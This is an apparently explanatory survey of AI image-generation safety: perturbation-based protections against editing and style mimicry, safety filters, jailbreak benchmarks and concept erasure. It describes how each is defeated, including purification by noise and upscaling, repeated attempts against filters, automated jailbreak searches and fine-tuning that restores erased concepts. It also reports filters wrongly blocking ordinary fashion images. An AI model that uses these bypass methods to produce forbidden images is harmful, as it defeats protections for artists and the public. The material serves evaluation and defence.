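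*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which protects photographs from AI editing by changing each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. Its simpler version makes the encoder treat the photograph as a plain grey image. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn a protected photograph of two men into a wedding picture, the result had visible flaws but still showed wedding suits. A stronger version, which targets the finished edit, prevented the suits from appearing. This version needs so much memory that the researchers had to calculate its effect through only a few denoising steps.

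One test compared 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals using FID, where a higher score means more disruption. The encoder version of the protection scored 131 and the stronger version scored 168, compared with 83 for random noise of the same size.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) is designed to protect an artist's style from a mimic who fine-tunes a model on the artist's work. The tool first makes a copy of each artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then changes the original so that an image encoder represents it more like the copy. Because both show the same subject, the change mainly affects how the encoder represents style. The change is limited to 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look.

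Artists who compared the mimic's pictures with the originals rated the protection successful 93.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the mimic trained on unprotected work. The rate was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the artist's pictures were protected. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the main survey were willing to post pictures altered this much.

Anti-DreamBooth alters photographs of people to protect them from DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a protection that works on the original model may fail on the new one. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a stand-in model and updating the alterations to the photographs.

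### The encoder is usually the weak part

In latent diffusion, an altered picture passes through the encoder before it reaches the denoiser, and in several experiments most of the damage arose in the encoder. These successes therefore don't necessarily show that diffusion itself is brittle.

Xue, Liang and colleagues found in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) that protective changes could be ten times as large in the latent code as in the pixels, after adjusting for scale. Encoding and decoding a protected picture without denoising produced much the same flaws as editing it. When the researchers altered the latent code directly, the denoiser's predictions remained reasonable, even with a limit on changes nearly ten times as large as the one used for pixels. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation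 Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also found that attacks were much weaker when they could not exploit the encoder.

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested diffusion models that work directly on pixels, without an encoder. They changed the pixel values of pictures by up to 16 out of 255 to increase each model's denoising error, had the model edit the altered pictures, and measured the quality of the edits with FID.

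| Model | Denoises | FID of edits, original pictures | FID of edits, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent codes | 45 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent codes | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

The changes severely damaged the latent models' edits but barely affected the pixel models' edits, probably because an editor adds noise to the picture before denoising it, and the denoiser is trained to handle noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16 out of 255 is about 0.125. At a signal weight of 0.8 and a noise weight of 0.6, it shifts a pixel by 0.1, much less than the typical noise of 0.6. If an encoder first amplified the change tenfold, the shift would be 1.0. This comparison is rough because a pattern across many pixels can stand out even if each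 pixel changes little.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) found that attacks on the denoiser did more damage than attacks on other parts of Stable Diffusion. However, an altered picture must pass through the encoder before it reaches the denoiser, and Xue and colleagues argue that attacks designed to fool the denoiser succeed mostly by distorting the latent code the encoder produces.

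The other study is harder to explain this way because it attacked pixel models. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to disrupt the denoiser's internal features instead of its final noise prediction, which spoiled the model's edits. They limited how different the picture could look and used a separate encoder and decoder to keep the changes natural. A denoiser that resists one kind of small change can therefore still be vulnerable to another.

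Together, the results support the claim that popular latent models have a fragile encoder and that pixel models resist the attacks designed for it, but not the broader claim that diffusion itself is brittle. The fragile encoder is still a practical weakness because many widely used models are latent. Protections that rely on this fragility could also stop working if developers replaced or strengthened the encoder. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that existing protections, designed for latent diffusion editors, already fail against some other models.

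### Removing the protection

Someone who wants to copy a protected picture can try to clean it first, which researchers call purification. Adding a little noise hides the protective change, and a denoiser trained on ordinary pictures then restores something close to the original. Xue and Chen tested this on AdvDM, a protection that maximises the denoiser's error and raised the FID of edits from 166 to 297. Cleaning the pictures with a strong pixel model lowered the FID to 161, so the protection no longer had a measurable effect. JPEG compression left it at 296, and cleaning with a latent model left it at 300, probably because the protection misled that model's encoder too.

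A copier can also weaken the protection by changing how they train. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied textual inversion, which personalises a model by learning only a vector for a new word. Protective changes mainly affected training at low and middle noise levels. At high levels, the denoiser can predict the noise well without relying much on the picture, so the protection barely affects the loss. The researchers trained only at high levels, compressed the pictures and focused training on the part of each picture that showed the subject. Against six protections, this worked about as well as training on clean pictures.

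The tests that matter most to artists compare the final imitations. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge imitations made from protected art. They found that simple, readily available methods such as upscaling could easily defeat every protection they tested, and concluded that these tools give artists a false sense of security.

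Shan and colleagues also tested Glaze against compression, added noise and upscaling, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time. These results seem to contradict the findings above, but Shan and colleagues upscaled the mimic's finished pictures, after the model had learned from protected art. Martin and colleagues describe a stronger method that adds noise to the protected art and upscales it before training. In some cases, people could not reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals. The method worked best on flat, smoothly coloured art, because rich textures hide the protective changes.

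LightShed removes Glaze's changes as well as Nightshade's. It treats a picture as protected only if the pattern it reconstructs contains enough information.

Developers have responded with new designs, but these involve trade-offs. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that larger pixel changes survive JPEG compression better but make the picture visibly noisy, and proposes changing the picture's frequency components instead. *VOID* (2026) increases the random variation that the encoder adds to each latent code until the code is mostly noise. This still depends on the encoder, so a copier could try to clean the picture before encoding it. Shih and colleagues' changes survived compression, cropping and cleaning with a latent model, but cleaning with a good pixel model is stronger than any of these.

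### Why time favours the copier

An artist has to choose a picture's protection before posting it, but a copier can save the picture and wait for a tool that removes the protection. The artist can upload a better-protected version later but cannot change the copies already saved. In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested whether a mimic could detect pictures protected by Glaze, and the detector found fewer than 53% of them. Two years later, LightShed could detect protected pictures and reconstruct the protective changes well enough to remove them.

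Glaze's developers, Shan and colleagues, warned users from the start that it was not a permanent solution and that future methods might expose art it had protected. They see it as a way to give artists some protection while legal and regulatory efforts continue. They have also disputed some claims that Glaze had been defeated, arguing that IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, works less well against carefully chosen Glaze settings.

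The value of temporary protection depends on what the artist would do without it. Even weak protection may deter a casual copier if the artist would post the picture anyway. But in the survey by Shan and colleagues, 53% of the artists who posted work online expected to reduce or remove it because of AI mimicry. If one of these artists keeps posting because of a tool that later fails, the artist may be worse off than without it.

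Salman and colleagues propose that developers help keep protections working by training each new model to treat the protective changes already added to images as backdoor triggers, so that it fails to edit those images. This would remove the need to re-protect published images, but only for models whose developers take part. It would also fail if someone removed the protective change before giving the image to the model.

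## Safety filters around the model

A company that hosts an image generator can check each prompt before the model runs and each picture before the customer receives it. It can also suspend people who keep asking for forbidden content. In OpenAI's own tests, these safeguards let through about 1% to 2% of requests designed to produce forbidden images. Outside testers have measured much higher rates, and for one pair of OpenAI models they found the opposite trend from OpenAI's tests.

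### What each layer can detect

A hosted service usually combines several safeguards, and each works with different information:

| Layer | Information it uses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The user's words and any uploaded pictures | Harm that appears only in the finished picture |
| Instruction-following model | The request and the conversation around it | A harmful purpose behind an ordinary request |
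| Generator | The encoded prompt and the noisy image | Anything its training did not teach it to avoid |
| Output classifier | The finished picture, sometimes with the prompt | Harm that depends on who is shown or how people will use the picture |
| Account monitoring | One user's requests over time | A first offence, or one person with several accounts |
| Provenance marks | None; they label the picture for later checks | Pictures that have lost their marks or never had any |

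The user talks to the instruction-following model, a language model that passes requests on to the generator. The language model can refuse a harmful request or turn it into an acceptable one.

Account monitoring helps because a single forbidden request may be a misunderstanding, while fifty variations of it suggest intent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts to misuse biology. The company suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of such attempts. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also asks developers whose apps serve individual users to attach a stable user identifier to each image request. Without it, OpenAI might be unable to tell a persistent offender from an app's other users.

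Provenance marks can help people discover later that a picture came from an AI model, but they don't stop anyone from making it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes two kinds. C2PA metadata is a record of origin attached to the file, which a screenshot doesn't preserve. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, so it can remain when the metadata is gone. A picture with neither mark may still be AI-generated, because many generators don't add them.

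### Why checking a prompt differs from checking a picture

A prompt check runs before the image is generated. The same prompt gives different images from different starting noise, and only some of them may break the rules. An output classifier runs on the finished image but may lack the context needed to interpret it. For example, a picture of a man in handcuffs could be a scene from an invented film or, if the prompt named a real politician, a fabricated arrest.

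To measure what each kind of check adds, OpenAI generated 3,112 images with Images 2.0 from prompts designed to produce violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27. Of the 658, 129 would have been caught only by the image check and 60 only by the prompt check.

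If the two checks failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both. The actual number was 27, which suggests that some images are difficult for both checks. Adding a third check of the same kind might therefore help less than its accuracy alone suggests.

The card also shows how one safety layer affects how well the next one performs. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, it often turned a harmful request into a safe one, and only 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in ordinary mode. But the filters caught 87.5% of those violations, compared with 96.1% in ordinary mode, so the share of all images that were harmful and undetected was almost the same, at 0.84% and 0.87%. The reasoning step probably removed many of the violations that the filters would have caught anyway.

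### Acceptable parts, unacceptable picture

Two things that are harmless separately can have a harmful meaning together. A syringe is an ordinary medical object and white powder could be flour, but a picture of both may suggest drug use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, define this failure as

$$F(v_1) = 1, \qquad F(v_2) = 1, \qquad F\big(G(v_1 \oplus v_2)\big) = 0$$

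Here $F$ is 1 for acceptable content and 0 for unacceptable content, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two concepts, and $G(v_1 \oplus v_2)$ is the image that combines them. The researchers tested 13 image models with about 20,000 prompts built from 51 concept pairs. They counted a failure only if both concepts appeared and the whole image was unsafe, which excluded unsafe images unrelated to the pair.

FLUX.1, an open-weight model, drew both concepts 99.35% of the time and avoided an unsafe result on only 1.57% of the prompts. About two-fifths of those safe results came from failing to draw one of the concepts. Models that followed prompts more faithfully produced unsafe results more often, and some weaker models looked safer only because they couldn't draw what the prompt described. Image models may lose this accidental protection as they improve.

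Each layer of filtering can miss pictures that are harmful only because of how they combine ordinary objects. The prompt contains no forbidden words for a text filter to catch, and an image classifier trained on nudity or gore detects only the ordinary objects. A model that examines the prompt and picture together has a better chance, but it must have learned what the combination means to people. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a detector for this problem, it performed worse on pairs that were not in its training data. Listing every harmful pair is also impractical, since 10,000 everyday concepts form about 50 million pairs.

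Animation creates a similar problem. OpenAI's Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can make short animations. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI warns in the system card that the movement or order of the frames can break the rules even when every frame is acceptable. OpenAI added restrictions for animations, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect.

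### What outside benchmarks measure

Safeguards are difficult to compare because researchers use different prompts, attacks and definitions of harm. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision, was designed to provide a common test of diffusion models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden output past a system's safeguards.

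Jin and colleagues' benchmark contains prompts and images that people have labelled. One part measures how well moderation filters work, and the other compares attacks on the models. Keeping them apart is useful because an attack may succeed either because the filter was poor or because the attack was unusually good. Testers can also check a filter's decisions against the human labels. Jin and colleagues found critical weaknesses in the existing filters they examined. The same design can test video generators.

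*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared two commercial image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The first test used 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories, and both products refused about 21% of them. The safe rate, which counts both refusals and harmless images, was 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5. The report's summary gives 60% and 48%, but its project page, *A Safety Report*, gives the lower figures. By either set of figures, Nano Banana Pro was more likely than Seedream 4.5 to produce a harmless image when it did not refuse.

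Safeguards were weakest against disturbing content and violence, where unsafe images exceeded 76% and 69%, respectively. Refusals were most common for sexual content. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had a similar imbalance. Sexual content declined from one version to the next, but violent and hateful content did not.

The researchers then used two sets of jailbreak prompts for nudity, violence and hate, with 100 prompts per category in each set. They generated one set themselves with an existing method and took the other from an earlier study's public release. A language model judged the pictures. These are the rates of harmful images for whichever set did worse:

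| Category | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 25% | 19% |
| Hate | 33% | 84% |
| Average | 27.7% | 38.3% |

Nano Banana Pro has the better average, but Seedream 4.5 did better in two of the three categories. Seedream's poor average comes entirely from hateful images. The report's leaderboard makes the gap look wider, with scores of 54% and 19.7%, because in this test it counts only harmless pictures as safe and gives no credit for refusals. Someone who mainly wants to prevent fake nudes could reasonably prefer Seedream.

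The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Intellectual property was one of the safest categories when the prompts were explicit, with a safe rate of up to 75%, but one of the weakest in another test based on Chinese regulations and less obvious situations.

### Is Images 2.5 safer than Images 2.0?

OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes two versions of Images 2.5, the small, fast Flare and the base model Sunburst, which is built for quality. The September card compared both with Images 2.0. All the figures below come from prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive one.

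| System card | Model | Unsafe images that would reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Images 2.0 | 0.87% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.0, tested again | 1.64% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Sunburst | 1.72% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Flare | 2.14% |

None of the September differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, although the figures seem to show a small improvement. The measured rate for Images 2.0 nearly doubled between April and September. The card does not explain why, but a change in the prompts, the grader or the safeguards could have caused this. Such changes could also account for the higher figures for Images 2.6, so those figures don't show that it is less safe. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI tested Images 2.6 alongside Images 2.5 on 3,077 prompts and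 again found no significant overall difference.

White Circle, an AI security company, got a less favourable result when it used an automated search for prompts that get past the safeguards against nudity. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that attacks on OpenAI's Images 2.5 Flare succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Images 2.0. The success rate also rose for Google's models, from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. Both of OpenAI's newer models still did better than its older DALL-E 3, on which 13.3% of attacks succeeded.

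The closest comparison in OpenAI's card is the sexual content category, where the failure rate fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts the category contains, but the percentages fit a total of 193. If that is the total, failures fell from four to two, and those numbers are far too small to establish a trend.

Even with larger samples, the two tests could disagree without either being wrong. OpenAI gave every model the same set of prompts, while White Circle searched for approaches that work. A developer can correct the weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts reveals and still miss others that a search could find. OpenAI's test also covered many kinds of harm, while White Circle's covered only nudity.

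The choice of judge can also reverse how two models rank. Suppose an older model produces clearly explicit pictures 1% of the time and borderline ones another 1%, while a newer model produces 0.5% and 3%. The rate falls from 1% to 0.5% if the judge counts only the clear cases, but rises from 2% to 3.5% if the judge counts both. OpenAI used an automated grader and warns in its card that the labels may contain errors. White Circle also developed its own criteria and checked them against human reviewers.

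White Circle's counting method also raises its figures, because it counted an attack as successful if at least one of three images broke the rules. If the three images fail independently and every prompt is equally risky, its 7.8% corresponds to about 2.7% per image and its 3.3% to about 1.1%. These per-image rates are closer to OpenAI's figures, but the newer model still looks worse.

If failures are concentrated in certain prompts, however, the counting rule can change which model looks safer. Suppose the older model fails every time on 3% of prompts, while the newer one has a one-in-three chance of producing a bad image on each try for 6% of prompts. The newer model looks safer if we count bad images, with a rate of 2% against 3%, but less safe if we count prompts that produce at least one bad image in three tries, with a rate of 4.2% against 3%.

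OpenAI has therefore not shown that Images 2.5 is safer than Images 2.0, and White Circle's result gives reason to suspect that the newer model's protection against nudity is worse. The cause is unclear. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle considers two explanations possible: more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or developers may have put capability ahead of safety. The first would fit the findings on combined concepts, but White Circle has not tested either.

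Agreed standards would make such disputes easier to settle. A White Circle researcher quoted in Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) says these tests have no accepted minimum standard. White Circle wants governments to require independent evaluations. It sells security expertise and could benefit from such a rule, but OpenAI also has an interest in the results of its own tests.

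### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate protects poorly against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, close to Flare's result, the chance of at least one success is about 13% after ten attempts, 51% after 50 and 94% after 200. At Sunburst's measured rate of 1.09%, the number of attempts needed for an even chance rises only from about 50 to 63.

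Real attempts may not be independent. If 1.4% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, repeating one prompt 50 times leaves the chance at 1.4%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts. The 1.4% rate may also be wrong for that attacker, because it is an average over OpenAI's prompts.

Account monitoring can lower the chance that someone gets past the filter by limiting the number of attempts. If the filter fails on 1.4% of attempts, suspending the account after 20 attempts instead of allowing 50 would reduce the chance of at least one success from 51% to about 25%, unless the person opened another account. This may be cheaper than improving the classifier, whose failure rate would have to fall by more than half to achieve the same reduction over 50 attempts.

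Blocking the exact prompt that someone reports is less effective. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, researchers who reported a prompt to OpenAI in May 2026 believe the company tried to block it, but the block was easy to get around.

### The cost of false refusals

A service that refused every request would produce no unsafe images and get a perfect score on a test set made up only of harmful prompts, because such a test doesn't measure how often the service blocks acceptable images. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report this rate either.

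Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests could affect many people. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If the filters wrongly blocked one acceptable request in a thousand, about 4 million requests would fail each week, affecting somewhat fewer people if some were blocked repeatedly.

These errors can stop people from doing their work. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that stricter filtering blocks whole categories of clothing in ordinary fashion images and forces small businesses back to slow, expensive photo shoots. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does illustrate how small businesses can be harmed when a filter mistakes swimwear for pornography. A useful evaluation would include harmless pictures that resemble forbidden ones, such as medical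 diagrams, classical paintings and swimwear, and report both kinds of error.

### Which of these systems use diffusion?

Several of the products tested here may not be diffusion models, though FLUX.1 is one in the sense used here. OpenAI (2025) describes DALL-E as a diffusion model but the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't state how those models work, and the reported results for Images 2.6 don't show how that model works either. Ma and colleagues tested Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 only through their public interfaces, so the results don't depend on knowing how the models are designed. White Circle's tests of Google's models also don't establish how those models generate images.

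This uncertainty matters less for filters than for most other safeguards. A prompt check works on text and an output classifier works on a finished picture, so a company can use both with any kind of generator. However, their failure rates depend on the particular generator as well as the filters.

### Why filters do not bind users of open-weight models

A customer of a hosted service can reach the model only through the checks around it, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The developer also has no account to suspend, so only the user's hardware limits repeated attempts. Users can skip provenance marks if the software adds them after the picture is finished. Only the safeguards in the weights necessarily come with the download, which is why some developers try to remove unwanted concepts from the model itself.

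## Removing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer generates a chosen subject, style or kind of content. This change is part of every downloaded copy, unlike a filter or a method that steers the sampler away from the concept. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) wrote that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights. If so, an erased model would be safe to publish.

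A developer can instead remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and train a new model, but this is expensive and may not work. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered for explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the model still produced 417 images in which a detector found exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Erasing nudity from version 1.4 reduced its count to 134.

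Erasing a concept also differs from making a model forget a single image, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never trained on that image. Forgetting one painting would hardly affect the model's ability to imitate the artist's style.

### What "erased" should mean

The weakest standard for removal is that the model does not draw the concept when a prompt names it. Even this takes many images to test. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that a concept that seems gone can reappear when the same ordinary prompt starts from different noise. If the concept appears in 2% of images, a test with 20 images will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

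A stricter standard is that no input produces the concept, but nobody can test every prompt with every starting noise, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. The standard also has to exclude inputs that already show the concept, because a model that sharpens a blurred photograph of a church may not have learned what churches look like.

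The strictest standard is that nothing inside the model represents the concept any more. This is hard to define because concepts share parts. A model that has never seen a zebra might still draw one by combining a horse with stripes. It can also be unclear where a concept ends. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles, such as Edvard Munch's. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) proposes representing the target with varied prompts, since a single name may not cover it.

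### Teaching the model to steer away

Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced, needs only the concept's name and no training images. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that it will change. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The changing copy partly denoises an image, using the concept's name $c$ as the prompt.
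2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that unfinished image twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
3. The software subtracts a multiple $\eta$ of the difference between these predictions from the one made with the empty prompt.
4. It adjusts the changing copy so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to the result.

If $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights and $\theta$ for the changing ones, the target is

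$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. In the earlier guidance example, the denoiser predicted noise of −0.8 for the pixel without the prompt and −1 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the target is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. The recovered pixel is 0.2, compared with 0.35 for an empty prompt and 0.5 for the original prompted prediction. Prompting with the concept's name now moves the image away from the concept, and ordinary guidance amplifies this effect.

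The researchers trained for 1,000 steps and tested two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, which connect the prompt to the picture. It mainly affects prompts that contain the concept's name, so it suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other weights in the denoiser and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it is better suited to removing nudity. But when the researchers used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

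*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* also used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Recognition of the nine objects that were not being erased also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to remove, with recognition falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building.

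A larger $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. At $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, the figures were 92% and 34%.

### Editing the attention weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a single calculation. Their method, UCE, changes the tables of weights that turn text vectors into the keys and values used in cross-attention. For a table $W$, it finds

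$$\min_W \sum_{c \in E} \lVert Wc - W_{\text{old}}\,c^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in P} \lVert Wc - W_{\text{old}}\,c\rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $c^*$ is the replacement for each one, and $P$ is the list of concepts to preserve. To erase an artist, for example, the method gives the artist's name the keys and values of the word "art". The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute.

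The list of preserved concepts matters because removing one concept can also weaken similar ones. Suppose a text vector has two numbers and $W$ is (5, 1). An artist's name with the vector (1, 0) gets the value 5, and a similar artist's name with the vector (0.8, 0.6) gets 4.6. The smallest edit that lowers the first value to 1 changes $W$ to (1, 1), which also lowers the second value to 1.4. Keeping the second value at 4.6 requires changing $W$ to about (1, 6.3) instead, which could affect other words.

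Real text vectors have many more dimensions, which leaves room for more edits, but that room is still limited. UCE could erase 100 artists with little loss of quality (an FID of 15.1, compared with 14.5 for the original model), but erasing 500 raised the FID to 72.4.

Neither method necessarily removes the model's information about the concept's appearance. UCE changes only what the concept's name retrieves. *TRACE* (2025) analyses such an edit as replacing the name with a neutral word. UCE leaves the layers that draw the concept's shapes and textures unchanged, and another input might still activate them. ESD-u changes those layers, but it trains only on pictures generated from the concept's name, so it may mostly change how the model responds to that name.

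### Avoidance or removal

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from a concept it could still draw. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input.

To tell them apart, the researchers erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then applied four families of tests:

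- A search over inputs measures whether any text vector or prompt still produces the concept.
- Visual context measures whether the model can complete a picture of the concept that is partly hidden or only partly denoised.
- Extra noise during sampling measures whether the model can reach the concept by a different path.
- Tracking the replacement measures what the model draws instead as the erasure gets stronger.

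The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. The original model had completed 10 of the 50 denoising steps on the unfinished pictures. The last column shows accuracy on concepts nobody tried to erase (higher is better).

| Method | Concept's name | Searched text vector | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
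| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when tested with only the concept's name. But the search recovered the concept from UCE 71.2% of the time, so UCE had mostly taught the model to avoid the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept, resisted every test in the table but did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

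Some of these tests are more convincing than others. An unfinished picture from the original model already contains some of the concept's coarse structure, so completing it is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than generating the concept from scratch. For the extra-noise test, the researchers generated several images and kept the one that best matched the concept, which raises the rate. When they hid part of a picture and had the erased model fill it in, the classifier still recognised the concept 62% to 69% of the time, but the completed picture included the part that was never hidden. A similarity score for the filled-in area alone is more informative, and it fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

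As erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace the erased concept with one nearby alternative, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues interpret consistent replacements as a sign of removal and varied ones as a sign of avoidance, but acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

### Erased concepts that return by accident

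Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when nobody is trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on harmless images of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often four of the models produced the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

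| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

UCE barely changed under later training, although it did worst in the search by Lu and colleagues. Stability under later training and resistance to a determined search are therefore separate properties, and a developer has to test both. UCE's stability on unsafe content is also less impressive than it looks, because UCE had removed little of that content before the later training.

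Erased objects sometimes appeared when the prompt named something else. After researchers erased the concept of a car from one model, it generated a car when they prompted it for an aeroplane. A user could therefore encounter erased content without trying to.

A simplified mathematical model explains resurgence, the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights in certain directions. If any of these overlap with the directions that erasure changed, some of the concept must return. The effect can be large even when the overlap is small, because the weights can move a long way in some directions without changing the loss much.

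Deliberate fine-tuning is even more effective at restoring an erased concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning aimed at an erased concept brought it back with high visual quality after both ESD and UCE. So although UCE resists accidental resurgence, it does not prevent someone from deliberately restoring the concept.

### More robust erasure and its costs

Adversarially trained erasure repeatedly searches for an input that still produces the concept, then trains the model so that this input no longer works. A thorough search takes a lot of computation because it tests each candidate input at many noise levels. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows that searches using less computation find inputs that represent the concept less accurately, so the erasure misses more of it. The paper's method, S-GRACE,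 uses how the text encoder represents related meanings to guide a search that needs little computation, and erases a concept in about four minutes.

However, S-GRACE changes only the text encoder, a separate component that users of an open-weight model can replace. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLOCK, a method that aims to avoid this problem. BLOCK replaces a layer between the text encoder and the rest of the generator with a new network that imitates the layer but separates its signals into distinct features. The developer can then disable the features linked to a concept. BLOCK works on newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and its accuracy in removing styles on Flux was up to 21 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

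Kumar and colleagues describe the change as persistent under white-box access because the generator can't run without the layer. A user therefore can't simply detach the safeguard, but can still retrain the layer's weights.

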